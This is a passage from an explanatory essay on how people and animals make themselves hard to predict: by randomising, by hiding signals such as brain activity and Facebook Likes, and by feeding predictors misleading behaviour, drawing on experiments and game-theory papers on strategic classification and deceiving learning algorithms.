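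This seems especially relevant to a subject facing a good predictor. The Bayesian argument assumes the subject has a settled belief about what the predictor will guess, but each inclination the subject notices is evidence that the predictor has anticipated it. The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor acts before the subject chooses.

Icard's second reason is limited memory, and it applies even without an opponent. In his example, a driver will meet 35 stop signs on empty roads. At each one there is a 10% chance that a police officer is watching, and the fine is 20. Each stop wears out the car more than the last, and K stops cost 1.1^K in total.

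| Plan | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Stop at 32 signs and skip 3 | 27.1 |
| Skip each sign with a probability of 10% | 27.4 |
| Always stop | 28.1 |
| Always skip | 70.0 |

The best plan requires the driver to count the signs. A driver who can't remember earlier signs has to treat every sign the same way, and randomising then works better than always turning or never turning.

A subject who plays the digits of pi is as hard to predict as one who flips a coin, as long as the predictor doesn't discover the rule. But the subject has to know hundreds of digits and keep track of their place, whereas flipping a coin requires no memory.

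### People told to be random

Without a coin, people have to produce the randomness themselves. Wagenaar's 1972 review of the early experiments supported the common view that they can't. It also showed how much the experiments differed, for example in the number of options and whether people could see their earlier choices. The instructions differed too, with some researchers asking for "random" choices and others telling people to imagine drawing numbers from a hat.

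Guseva, Bogler and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction effects on randomness in sequence generation*, tested whether the wording of the instructions affects how random people's choices are. They gave each of 388 people one of five instructions and had them choose heads or tails 1,000 times, with one second for each choice. They then measured how uncertain each choice remained given the previous three, where 1 bit is the maximum.

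| Instruction | Median conditional entropy |
| --- | --- |
| Be as irregular and chaotic as possible | 0.94 bits |
| Imagine tossing a coin and report the result | 0.92 bits |
| Choose randomly | 0.84 bits |
| Say which of two coins is darker (they were identical) | 0.83 bits |
| Choose freely and spontaneously | 0.75 bits |

People chose significantly more randomly under the first two instructions than under the other three. People given the irregularity instruction were also told that someone looking at their choices shouldn't be able to see a pattern, which may have made them think about a predictor.

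Even a real coin would score about 0.03 bits below 1 on this measure, on average, because the researchers estimated the entropy from blocks of 200 choices, and short sequences contain accidental patterns. People in the first group therefore scored close to a coin. Adding 0.03 bits to each median corrects for this shortfall. For a predictor that has learned the person's habits and sees the last three choices, the bounds given earlier then put the best possible accuracy between about 52% and 60% for the "irregular" group and between 61% and 77% for the "free" group.

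The free-choice group was probably even more predictable than this. The researchers excluded 16 people who had pressed the same button throughout at least one block, and 11 of them came from that group.

The low score for free choice is another reason to suspect that habit contributed to the brain-scan results, since those experiments gave people a similar instruction.

People also departed from randomness in different ways. With a fair coin, runs of the same side average two flips. Runs averaged 1.88 for people imagining a coin, which fits the usual finding that people switch too often, but 3.04 for those told to choose randomly and 3.39 for those told to choose freely. Individuals varied widely around these averages, and some evidently stayed on one side for a long time.

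### People playing to win

People randomise better when randomness is useful to them than when they are asked for it. In 1992, Rapoport and Budescu had people play a two-option game against each other for money. Sundvall and Dyson report that these players came noticeably closer to randomness than people who were asked to produce random sequences. Players in a game have a reason to avoid patterns, and they get regular feedback on whether they have succeeded.

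Icard notes that some of Rapoport and Budescu's players did as well as a random player or better by using simple fixed strategies. This is possible because a random player only breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. In Sundvall and Dyson's first rock-paper-scissors experiment, one computer opponent followed a fixed rule in 70% of rounds and otherwise chose at random. Someone who had worked out the rule could win about 80% of rounds. The 40 players won 49% against this opponent and 33% against one that always chose at random. Rolling a die would have won 33% against both, so randomising would have lowered the players' win rate against the rule-following opponent.

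People seem to choose randomly when they fail to outguess an opponent. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* finds that players choose more randomly after a loss, and that those who do this most are the least successful. It explains random choice as a safe default against a stronger opponent. But players can outguess most of the opponents in such experiments, so choosing randomly after each loss wastes opportunities to win.

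*Characterizing human random-sequence generation* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021) is the most direct test of how random people can be. Students tried to produce a random sequence of 200 rock-paper-scissors moves, then played 200 rounds against a computer, then tried to produce another random sequence. The computer looked for patterns in the player's moves and in how the player responded to wins, losses and ties. The researchers told one group of students that the computer was looking for these patterns and that they had to be as random as possible to win. They told the other group only to win.

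Wong and colleagues measured randomness by how much a compression program could shorten each sequence. They used a scale on which computer-generated random sequences average 1, and 95% of those sequences scored between 0.973 and 1.027. During the game, the average scores of both groups of students fell within this range, and the researchers conclude that the students' play was statistically indistinguishable from a pseudo-random generator's. The averages were lower before and after the game.

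Telling players about the computer's method made no detectable difference. They may have worked out from losing that it was predicting them, and knowing that you should be random doesn't tell you how to be. Players switched moves too often before the game and less so during it. That improvement persisted afterwards, but their overall randomness score fell back. Players who believed they had become more random were no more likely to have done so.

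But only 7 of the 99 students in these two groups beat the computer. They started with 100 points and finished with an average of 76 in the uninformed group and 79 in the informed group, so on average they lost over 20 more rounds than they won. Someone playing truly at random would have beaten this computer more than a third of the time, even allowing for the points it gained when players responded too late, so the students' choices were predictable enough for an opponent to exploit.

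Two features of the test explain the difference. First, it compares an average over about 50 people with the range for single random sequences. Averages vary much less than single scores, so a group average such as 0.98 would fall well within that range, even though 50 truly random sequences would almost never have an average that low.

Second, the compression program received only the player's own moves, while the computer opponent also used the result of each round. A sequence that looks perfectly random on its own can be completely predictable from the results. Consider a subject in matching pennies who repeats a choice after winning and changes it after losing. The subject wins when the predictor guesses the other side and loses when it guesses the same side, so the subject's next choice is always the opposite of the predictor's last guess. If the predictor has been guessing by coin flip,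 the subject's choices will be as random as the coin, and no test on those choices alone could find a pattern. But a predictor that uses its own last guess will be right every time.

### Animals against weak and strong predictors

*Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games* (Harré, 2018) reanalysed an experiment in which three rhesus monkeys played matching pennies tens of thousands of times for rewards, against two programs that predicted their choices from different inputs. The weaker program looked for patterns in the monkey's last four choices. The stronger one also considered which of those choices had earned a reward. Both programs chose at random unless they found a statistically significant pattern.

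Against the weaker program, all three monkeys relied increasingly on what had happened in the previous round. By the end, this almost completely determined one monkey's next choice, so a predictor with that information could have been correct nearly every time. The weaker program didn't have it, so the habit may not have hurt the monkey's results. Against the stronger program, the influence of the previous round declined over time in all three monkeys.

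The monkeys thus became less predictable in the ways that the predictor could exploit. We would expect this from animals that learn from rewards, even if they don't understand randomness. It also means that a subject who has learned to defeat one predictor may still be easy to predict using different inputs.

In Wang, Ortega and colleagues' *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* (2022), five mice played the same game against the stronger program by choosing between two water spouts. After about eight weeks of training, they earned a reward in 44% of rounds, compared with the 50% they would have earned by choosing at random, so the program was right 56% of the time. As with the students, the program had this advantage even though the choices looked almost random, with the entropy of sequences of three choices averaging 2.87 bits out of a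 possible 3.

The mice's choices fitted a model that combines learning from rewards with a tendency to repeat recent choices. The researchers fitted the same model to other mice in a task with no opponent, where one spout gave rewards more often than the other for a while. Those mice followed their preferences, as estimated by the model, much more closely, while the mice facing the predictor were nearly equally likely to choose either spout on most rounds. So the competitive game seems to have made behaviour more variable, although different mice played each game.

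Rats provide some evidence of how a brain might do this. Wang, Ortega and colleagues describe an experiment by Tervo and colleagues in which rats also played matching pennies against a computer. Raising noradrenaline, a chemical that affects alertness, suppressed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The rats' past rewards then had less influence on their choices, which became more random. This suggests that animals can vary how much they rely on experience, and may become unpredictable partly by relying on it less.

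Pigeons illustrate Icard's point about memory. In a 1993 experiment by Machado that Icard describes, pigeons pecked a left or right key and received more food the more evenly they produced all possible sequences of a given length. For sequences of one peck, the best strategy is to alternate keys, and the pigeons learned to do this. For sequences of two, the best strategy is to repeat left-left-right-right, which they learned with slightly more difficulty.

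A pigeon could produce every three-peck sequence equally often by repeating left-left-left-right-left-right-right-right, but none did. Almost all eventually pecked in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from coin flips. Random pecking also produces every sequence about equally often in the long run, and the pigeon doesn't have to remember an eight-step pattern. The apparatus rewarded variety and didn't predict the pigeons' pecks, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done against an opponent.

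## Subjects who hide signals

A *masking* subject chooses for their own reasons but tries to keep the predictor from finding out the choice beforehand. Masking takes an input away from one predictor, but another predictor that still has the input can do as well as before. A subject who flips a coin doesn't need to hide anything, because nobody can know the choice before the coin lands. Randomising therefore lowers the noise ceiling for every predictor that has to guess in advance.

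A subject who masks signals can still take the better option every time. In the earlier example, one option is worth 3, the other is worth 2, and the subject loses 3 when the prediction is correct. If only the subject knows which option is better in each round, flipping a coin still gives 1 on average, while always taking the better option gives 3 − 3a, where a is the predictor's accuracy. This is 1.5 if masking reduces the predictor to guessing, and it is more than the coin gives as long as accuracy stays below 67%. But if the same option were better in every round, masking would be pointless, since the predictor could learn the choice from earlier rounds.

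### What the predictor loses

Suppose a person chooses between two equally common options, and two signals, such as the person's words and tone of voice, each point to one option. The first signal matches the choice 80% of the time and the second 70%, and their errors are independent.

| Signals the predictor has | Best accuracy | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 80% | 0.45 |
| Stronger only | 80% | 0.50 |
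| Weaker only | 70% | 0.61 |
| Neither | 50% | 0.69 |

The two signals disagree in 38 of every 100 cases, and the stronger one is right in 24 of those 38. The best guess therefore always follows the stronger signal, so hiding the weaker one doesn't reduce the predictor's accuracy, while hiding the stronger one reduces it by ten percentage points. Hiding the weaker signal does worsen the log loss, because the predictor can no longer tell whether the signals agree, and the best guess is 90% likely to be right when they do but only 63% likely when they don't.

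A weak signal can matter more when the predictor has another weak signal. If there is a second independent signal that is right 70% of the time, the two weak signals outweigh the strong one when they both contradict it. Accuracy with all three is 82.6%, so hiding either weak signal now lowers accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

These figures assume that the predictor knows which signal is missing. If the subject's words stop carrying information but the predictor keeps relying on them, its accuracy drops to 50%, even though it could reach 70% using tone of voice. Hiding a signal therefore lowers accuracy most before the predictor detects the change.

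### Which signals people can control

People have the most control over records that they create deliberately, such as posts and survey answers, because they can choose not to create them. They have less control over what they reveal in conversation, where silence can look suspicious. Contestants on *Golden Balls* chose their words to win each other's trust, but the kind of promise they made still helped predict whether they would steal.

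Faces, voices and small movements are harder to control, partly because people don't know what they reveal. *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference* mentions algorithms that infer someone's emotional state from their typing rhythm, which most people never think about. Brain signals are probably the hardest to control, but some are much easier to disturb than others.

### The duel

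In *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2016) set up a "duel" between ten people and a computer that read each person's brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Subjects won a point if they pressed a foot button while a light on the screen was green, and lost a point if they pressed it after the light turned red (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016, *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*).

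The computer searched for the *readiness potential*, a slow change in voltage over the brain's movement areas that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement. It checked the most recent 1.2 seconds of the recording a hundred times a second and turned the light red if it predicted a movement.

In the first stage, the light turned red at random times, and the researchers used the recordings to train the computer. In the second, the computer controlled the light, but the subjects didn't know this. Before the third, the researchers told them that the computer was predicting when they would move and asked them to be unpredictable.

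| Outcome of the round | Random light | Predictor, subjects unaware | Predictor, subjects warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressed while the light was green | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed after it turned red | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Started to move after it turned red, then stopped | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Light turned red, no visible movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

The warning made no detectable difference. Subjects pressed before the red light about as often as they had without the warning, and their readiness potentials looked the same. With only ten people, though, an improvement of about six percentage points would still fit the data.

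The duel is also a weaker test of masking than it seems. The researchers told the subjects that the computer was using their past actions. Anyone who believed this would have tried to vary the timing of their presses and would have had no reason to hide a brain signal.

It's hard to determine the computer's accuracy from this table. When the light turned red and the subject didn't press, the computer may have been wrong, or the subject may have been about to press and then stopped. Blankertz and colleagues report a separate sign of movement preparation in these rounds, so at least some of them were probably cancelled presses.

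To see when the predictions came, the researchers had the computer record its prediction but leave the light green in 40% of the rounds in the last two stages. Many predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the leg muscles became active, but most came at around the same time. Much of the computer's success therefore resembles that of the rock-paper-scissors robot, which reacts to a movement that has already begun.

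Subjects hardly ever moved if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. An early prediction can therefore be wrong about what a subject does even if it correctly identifies what they were preparing to do.

*A Man vs. Machine Shootout Duel* (2014), an early conference abstract by Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, reports that the computer predicted 52% of movements and that participants "consistently lost the duel". Under the scoring rule above, the later figures don't support the claim that they lost. Per hundred rounds, subjects won about 32 points and lost 20 before the warning, and won 31 and lost 23 after it. They did much worse than against the random light, but they came out ahead. If the movements they started and then stopped count as wins for the computer, the contest was roughly even.

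### Trying to suppress a brain signal

A later experiment tested masking more directly, by showing people the signal they were supposed to hide. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021) had participants press a pedal 100 times to train a classifier. Participants then pressed it another 300 times, and after each press a number on the screen showed how large the readiness potential had been, with 50 as the average. They had to find a mental strategy that kept the number low, without moving abnormally.

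The researchers found no evidence that the 19 people they analysed could suppress the signal. They write that people are "unable to willfully suppress" it, which is a stronger claim than a null result from one session can support. With longer training, people can learn to control other slow brain signals of the same general type, and some paralysed patients have communicated this way.

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues cite earlier work in which the readiness potential was almost absent before movements that followed a deliberate decision about what something was worth. If that holds generally, a predictor that relies on the readiness potential could fail on important decisions even if nobody is masking it. In these experiments the signal also indicated only when someone would move, whereas a player in matching pennies needs to hide which side they will choose.

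Other brain signals are easier to disturb. Concealed-information tests try to detect whether someone recognises a detail that they deny knowing. *Lying in the Scanner* (2011), by Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, reports that the accuracy of a test based on brain scans fell from 100% to 33% when people used countermeasures. These figures can't be applied to predictions of choices, because the tests detect what a person knows, but they do show that people can interfere with a brain recording.

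### Removing Facebook Likes

Likes are among the easiest signals to hide, since anyone can delete one. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Likes of about 58,000 volunteers to predict facts about them. The AUC was 0.88 for telling gay men from straight men and 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans. *Hiding opinions from machine learning* lists age, ethnicity, intelligence and substance use among the other traits that algorithms have inferred from Likes.

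Most of the Likes that helped the model had no obvious link to the traits it predicted. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, and liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Someone who removed only the Likes that seemed revealing would probably have left many others that the model could use.

In *Enhancing Transparency and Control When Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (2017), Daizhuo Chen, Samuel Fraiberger and colleagues used the predictive model itself to identify what a user should hide. Suppose a model gives each Like a weight, adds up the weights, and infers a trait if the total is above 0.9. A user has four relevant Likes with weights of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 1.4. Hiding the first lowers the total to 0.8, so the model no longer infers the trait. Chen and colleagues call this *cloaking*. They found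 that users usually had to cloak only a small part of their activity to block an inference.

Masking Likes blocked wrong inferences more easily than correct ones, probably because someone who has a trait tends to have many Likes that point to it, whereas a mistaken inference may rest on two or three. Masking therefore gives the least protection to people who have a trait they want to hide.

Companies can also make cloaking harder. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues found a simple change to the model that forced users to hide substantially more. One way to do this is to spread the weight over more Likes. If the same total of 1.4 came from seven Likes with a weight of 0.2 each, the user would have to hide three of them to get below 0.9.

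*The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (Goethals, 2023) found that cloaking also became less effective over time, as people left new traces from which an algorithm could recover the hidden trait. The decline was significantly slower when users cloaked "metafeatures", which group related traces together, instead of single items. For example, a user who hides everything to do with music also hides any later Like for a band.

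The cloaking in both papers needs the platform's cooperation, because the platform keeps the data and agrees not to use it for a particular inference. Cloaking is therefore a reasonable model of a privacy setting but a poor model of a contest with an opponent.

There is also much less evidence about choices than about traits. None of these results shows whether hiding Likes makes it harder to predict what someone will buy next week. It might make little difference, because the records that helped digital twins most were about the same topic as the question, so those are probably the ones a person should hide. Researchers could test this directly by telling people like the *Golden Balls* contestants which signals the algorithm uses, then checking whether it still predicts their choices better than guessing.

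### Disguised writing

Research on writing style offers a comparison with people who actively tried to defeat a predictor, although here again the predictor's target isn't a choice but who wrote a text. In *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt asked people to hide their identity while writing a passage. This reduced the accuracy of standard methods for recognising authors to the level of random guessing. The writers weren't professionals, knew nothing about these methods and spent little time on the task.

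So people can sometimes mask a habit they can't describe. Changing everything about how you write may be enough, even if you don't know which features the program counts. But this is easier than masking a habit in a game, because a writer has time to revise and the program can't respond.

### How the predictor can respond

The predictor can respond by finding another input that is correlated with the hidden one. In the earlier example, suppose the subject hides the signal that is right 80% of the time, but the predictor finds a substitute that matches it 90% of the time. If the mismatches are random, the substitute agrees with the choice 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Hiding the original signal then lowers the predictor's accuracy by 6 points instead of 10.

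A predictor may replace a hidden signal with one the subject doesn't control. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes "shadow profiles", which some platforms can use to predict personal information about people who have never used those platforms. Deleting an account can't remove what a platform infers from other people's data.

Correlated inputs also make it hard for subjects to hide only one trait. Goethals found that cloaking an unwanted trait partly concealed traits that people wanted the platform to know, such as those behind the recommendations they liked. Anyone who hides enough related information to conceal a trait will probably get worse recommendations.

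A second response is to train on people who mask their signals. The authorship researchers Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt tried a version of this in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* (2012), training a classifier that distinguished disguised passages from ordinary ones with about 97% accuracy. The classifier didn't identify who had written the disguised passages, but a predictor could use one like it to decide when to stop trusting a signal. In the two-signal example, switching from the useless signal to the weaker one would raise accuracy by 20 points.

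Retraining should be easier for choices than for traits. A shop soon learns whether a customer bought the product, so it can use each masked choice as a new training case, but a platform that guesses someone's sexuality may never learn whether it was right.

### When silence gives the answer away

A predictor can also treat the hiding as an input. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that this can make hiding useless. Economists call the argument *unravelling*.

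Suppose a shop charges more to people who are likely to buy, and lets customers share their browsing histories before it sets a price. The customers fall into five equally large groups, whose histories show a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of buying. Sharing is free and nobody can fake a history.

1. If nobody shares, the shop treats everyone as 50% likely to buy. The 10% and 30% groups can get a lower price by sharing, so they do.
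2. The silent shoppers are now 70% likely to buy on average, so the shop raises its price for them. The 50% group shares.
3. The average among the rest is 80%, so the 70% group shares as well.
4. Only the 90% group is still silent, and the shop knows exactly who they are.

The shop ends up with as much information as if sharing were compulsory. This argument depends on everyone wanting the shop to draw the same kind of conclusion. In matching pennies, the subject has no reason to prefer being suspected of heads or of tails, so a straight face reveals nothing if the subject always keeps one, but it is a perfect signal if the subject keeps one only before playing heads.

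*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, and the first player earned more for a higher one. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should reveal it.

In practice, players revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Hiding low numbers worked because the guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high on average. They made this mistake without getting repeated feedback. A model trained on what silent people went on to do gets that feedback in every training case, so hiding may work better against a person than against such a model.

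Unravelling also stops early if some people have nothing to share. Suppose that for every shopper with a browsing history there is another, equally likely to buy, who has none. The shop can't tell shoppers who have no history from those who are hiding one. Shoppers in the 10%, 30% and 50% groups still share their history if they have one, but the silent shoppers are now about 59% likely to buy on average, so those in the 70% and 90% groups get a better price by keeping quiet.

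## Subjects who feed the predictor misleading behaviour

False evidence can harm a predictor's accuracy more than missing evidence. If a shopper hides their browsing history, the shop can still use its baseline prediction. But if the shopper spends an evening looking at budget brands in the hope of getting a lower price, a predictor that relies on that history can do much worse than the baseline, and the shopper can often choose which mistake it makes.

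### Why accuracy is no protection

A predictor can have the best possible accuracy on past data and still be open to manipulation. The argument has four premises:

1. The predictor's output depends on the evidence in a fixed way.
2. The subject controls some of the evidence.
3. The output matters to the subject.
4. Changing the evidence costs the subject less than the better output is worth.

If all four are true, the subject gains by changing the evidence. Training a model for accuracy doesn't prevent this, because it favours any input that correlated with the outcome in the past, even one that is easy to fake. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in a family's home is closely related to a child's success at school, so an accurate model would use it. But parents who find this out can fill the attic with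 unread books.

The argument doesn't apply to a predictor that ignores the evidence, but such a predictor would be no more accurate than the baseline. It still applies to predictors that keep learning, because they learn by a fixed rule, and a subject who knows the rule can plan around it.

People control some of a predictor's inputs more than others. They can't change their age, but they choose every answer they give in a survey, so anyone could mislead a digital twin built from their answers.

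The deterrents to misleading a predictor have to be measured case by case, and they aren't always financial. Contestants on *Golden Balls* could promise anything without a financial penalty, but some seem to have disliked lying enough to choose a weaker promise.

The argument also assumes that the subject knows which change would help and that the change does not affect the predicted outcome. If parents buy the books and read them with their child, the child may really do better at school, which would make the prediction right.

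### A threshold that people can reach

Hardt and colleagues turn the problem into a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a rule f that gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. The Contestant has features x and can change them to y at a cost of c(x, y), so the Contestant's payoff is

f(y) − c(x, y)

A Contestant gains 2 from being accepted instead of rejected, so one facing rejection will change their features only if they can reach some accepted set of features at a cost of less than 2. The Jury wants f(y) to match the correct answer for the *original* features x.

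Suppose a lender wants to lend only to people who will choose to repay, and the only thing it knows about each applicant is how many of the last nine weeks they saved money in. There are 100 applicants. Ten normally save in none of the nine weeks, ten in one week, and so on up to nine. Those who normally save in five or more weeks will repay, and the others won't. A loan is worth £10 to any applicant, and each extra week of saving costs £4 in inconvenience, so nobody will add more than two weeks. Extra saving doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

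| Weeks needed for a loan | Who adds extra weeks | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, applicants don't know the rule | Nobody | 100% |
| 5, applicants know the rule | Those with 3 or 4 | 80% |
| 6, applicants know the rule | Those with 4 or 5 | 90% |
| 7, applicants know the rule | Those with 5 or 6 | 100% |

With a threshold of 5, twenty people who won't repay get loans. A lender that expects this can set the threshold at 7, which those people can't reach. But twenty people who will repay then have to save in extra weeks to qualify, at a total cost of £120. If they don't, the lender wrongly refuses them and its accuracy is 80% again.

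The lender can recover full accuracy only because everyone has the same costs. Suppose half the applicants at each level can't add any weeks, perhaps because they are paid monthly. A threshold of 5 then lets in ten people who won't repay, a threshold of 7 shuts out ten who will, and a threshold of 6 makes five mistakes of each kind. No threshold does better than 90%, because an applicant who shows six weeks of saving may normally save in six weeks or in only four. Differences in people's ability to manipulate therefore cause errors that the lender can't eliminate by changing the threshold, whereas it can subtract a shift that is the same for everyone.

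Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that manipulation can even help the predictor if it is easiest for the people the predictor is meant to select. For example, extra saving would be good evidence that a borrower is reliable if only reliable borrowers could manage it.

The best rule is harder to find when there are many features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the lender's, where each set of features has its own price and the cost of a change is the difference between two prices. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding rules that are only locally optimal, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Both hardness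 results concern the worst case. Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier on spam data from a Brazilian social network, even with a small amount of gaming and a roughly guessed cost function.

### Kenyan phone users who knew the rule

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested these ideas in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025). They built an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how people used their phones. It imitated the apps that many Kenyans borrow from, which base loan decisions on phone data.

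In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour. In others, the app paid them for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, so that the researchers could measure how easily people changed it. In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they had a particular trait, such as a high income.

The researchers assume that changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd², where c is higher for behaviours that are harder to change. If the rule pays β for each unit, the person's gain is

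βd − ½cd²

which is largest when d = β/c. With money in US cents, they estimated c at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. A payment of one cent per unit should therefore produce about 29 extra texts but only two extra calls. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* lists the costs of more than 60 behaviours. Increasing the number of different people who text you, for example, is over a hundred times as costly by this measure as sending more texts yourself.

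The formula also shows that the more weight a rule gives to a behaviour, the more people will change it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that it is "self-undermining" for AI systems to exploit past regularities aggressively, because other people and systems then adapt faster.

Björkegren and colleagues compared a standard rule, trained on behaviour from the unpaid weeks, with a "strategy-robust" rule, which minimises the error expected after people respond to the rule. When predicting income, the standard rule reduced the payment by 0.395 cents for each text sent, because high earners sent fewer texts. The robust rule reduced it by only 0.107 cents per text and relied more on behaviours that were harder to change.

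The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two rules and either kept it secret or disclosed it. People who saw the rule also got a calculator showing what different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical gap in dollars (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid and what it should have paid given the person's real trait, pooled across all traits.

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
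| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule at the same time would have limited the increase to 9.3%. With disclosure, the robust rule's advantage of 51 cents was statistically significant across all traits but not for income alone.

The researchers' model had predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, so the participants did less harm than expected. The rules also weren't very informative even without manipulation. Phone use explained under 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so the experiment can't show how much manipulation would hurt a good predictor. And most of the targets were traits, which people couldn't change for a week's payment, whereas a subject who is hiding a choice can also change the choice itself.

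The experiment gives good evidence that subjects need to know the rule to mislead the predictor. Among people who knew it, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 38.5% among people who didn't. For example, people who didn't know the rule and were asked to look like high earners seem to have made fewer calls and sent more texts, when the rule rewarded the opposite. Many of these estimates are imprecise, but the difference suggests that people are poor at guessing what a predictor has learned.

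### Misled predictors that stay accurate

Music listeners may mislead a recommendation algorithm to get better recommendations. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment with a custom-built music player in which researchers varied what listeners knew about the algorithm and what they could gain by influencing it. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they already act strategically on real platforms. Some said they ignore things they like to avoid seeing too much of the same kind.

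The survey came straight after an experiment on this subject, which may have led people to remember such behaviour or exaggerate it. It also doesn't show how much they changed their recommendations. But if the habit is common, a platform that treats every skipped song as a disliked song will learn the wrong tastes. It may still predict skips very well, because a listener who keeps skipping songs they like is behaving as the model predicts.

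Subjects can also mislead a predictor that sets the terms of a deal. In a *Stackelberg game*, one side, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other side, the follower, then responds. A leader who doesn't know what the follower wants can try to learn it from the follower's choices. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies followers who exploit this by acting as if they wanted something else.

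Suppose a shop sells a weekly box of groceries. It charges £9 to customers who value the box at £10, and £5 to those who value it at £6. It first offers each new customer the box at £8 to find out which kind they are. A customer who values the box at £10 would gain £2 by accepting, but refuses. The shop then charges them £5 a week, so they gain £5 a week instead of £1. The refusal costs the customer £2 and earns them £40 over the next ten weeks.

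The shop predicts that this customer will refuse a price of £9 and accept £5. Both predictions are correct as long as the customer keeps pretending, but the shop loses £4 a week. Checking a predictor's accuracy therefore can't rule out manipulation, because the subject may have chosen the predicted behaviour to mislead it.

Gan and colleagues show that a leader who expects deception can reduce the loss with a carefully designed policy. Finding the best policy is easy if followers are honest, but computationally intractable if they may be deceptive. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) treats the follower's choice of deception as an optimisation problem.

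### Building a pattern and then breaking it

Other subjects keep up the misleading behaviour only until it has served its purpose. Suppose someone plays 100 rounds of matching pennies, the first 99 for one penny each and the last for 200 pennies. The predictor guesses whichever side has come up more often, starting with heads. The subject plays heads 99 times and loses 99 pennies, then plays tails and wins 200. The predictor was right 99% of the time but lost 101 pennies overall. Training it for accuracy wouldn't have helped, because every round has equal weight in a measure of accuracy.

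If every round is worth the same, a subject loses about as much building a pattern as they win by breaking it. A subject who plays heads 50 times and then tails 50 times loses about 50 pennies and wins about 50 back. The limit on regret extends this result to any sequence of choices. Either always guessing heads or always guessing tails would be right at least half the time, and the randomised predictors described earlier make at most about 4 more errors than the better of these in 100 rounds, or 40 more in 10,000. The subject can therefore win at most about 8 pennies on average in 100 rounds. In 10,000 rounds the limit is about 80 pennies, which is less than a hundredth of a penny per round.

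A subject who knows how the predictor learns can win an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis explain how in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026). After each play of heads, the predictor leans slightly towards heads, so the subject does better by playing tails next, then heads again. A subject who flips a coin gains nothing from these shifts. Random errors in the predictor's records don't reliably protect it, because under fairly broad conditions the subject can still win at the same rate.

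In matching pennies, the predictor loses whatever the subject gains, so a limit on the predictor's losses also limits the subject's gains. Most situations aren't like this. A borrower and a lender, for example, can both gain from a loan. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) works out what a subject can gain in such games.

Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the subject could earn per round by publicly committing to a probability for each option and letting the predictor make its best response. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a subject can get as close as they like to this value against any predictor with low regret. The subject can't do better in the long run in zero-sum games, or in any game where the predictor has only two possible responses, such as guessing A or guessing B.

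In the earlier example, the subject values A at 3 and B at 2, and loses 3 when the predictor is right. Committing to a coin flip earns an average of 1 per round. If the subject instead plays A for 500 rounds, the predictor learns this and the subject earns nothing. Switching to B for the next 500 rounds earns 2 per round until the predictor adjusts. The average is about 1, so misleading the predictor earns no more than flipping a coin.

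When the predictor has three possible responses (guess A, guess B or pass), the subject can earn much more by building a pattern and then breaking it. The table is based on an example from Deng and colleagues, with labels and one number added. Each cell gives the subject's payoff first and the predictor's second.

| | Predictor guesses A | Predictor guesses B | Predictor passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
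| **Subject chooses A** | 0, +0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
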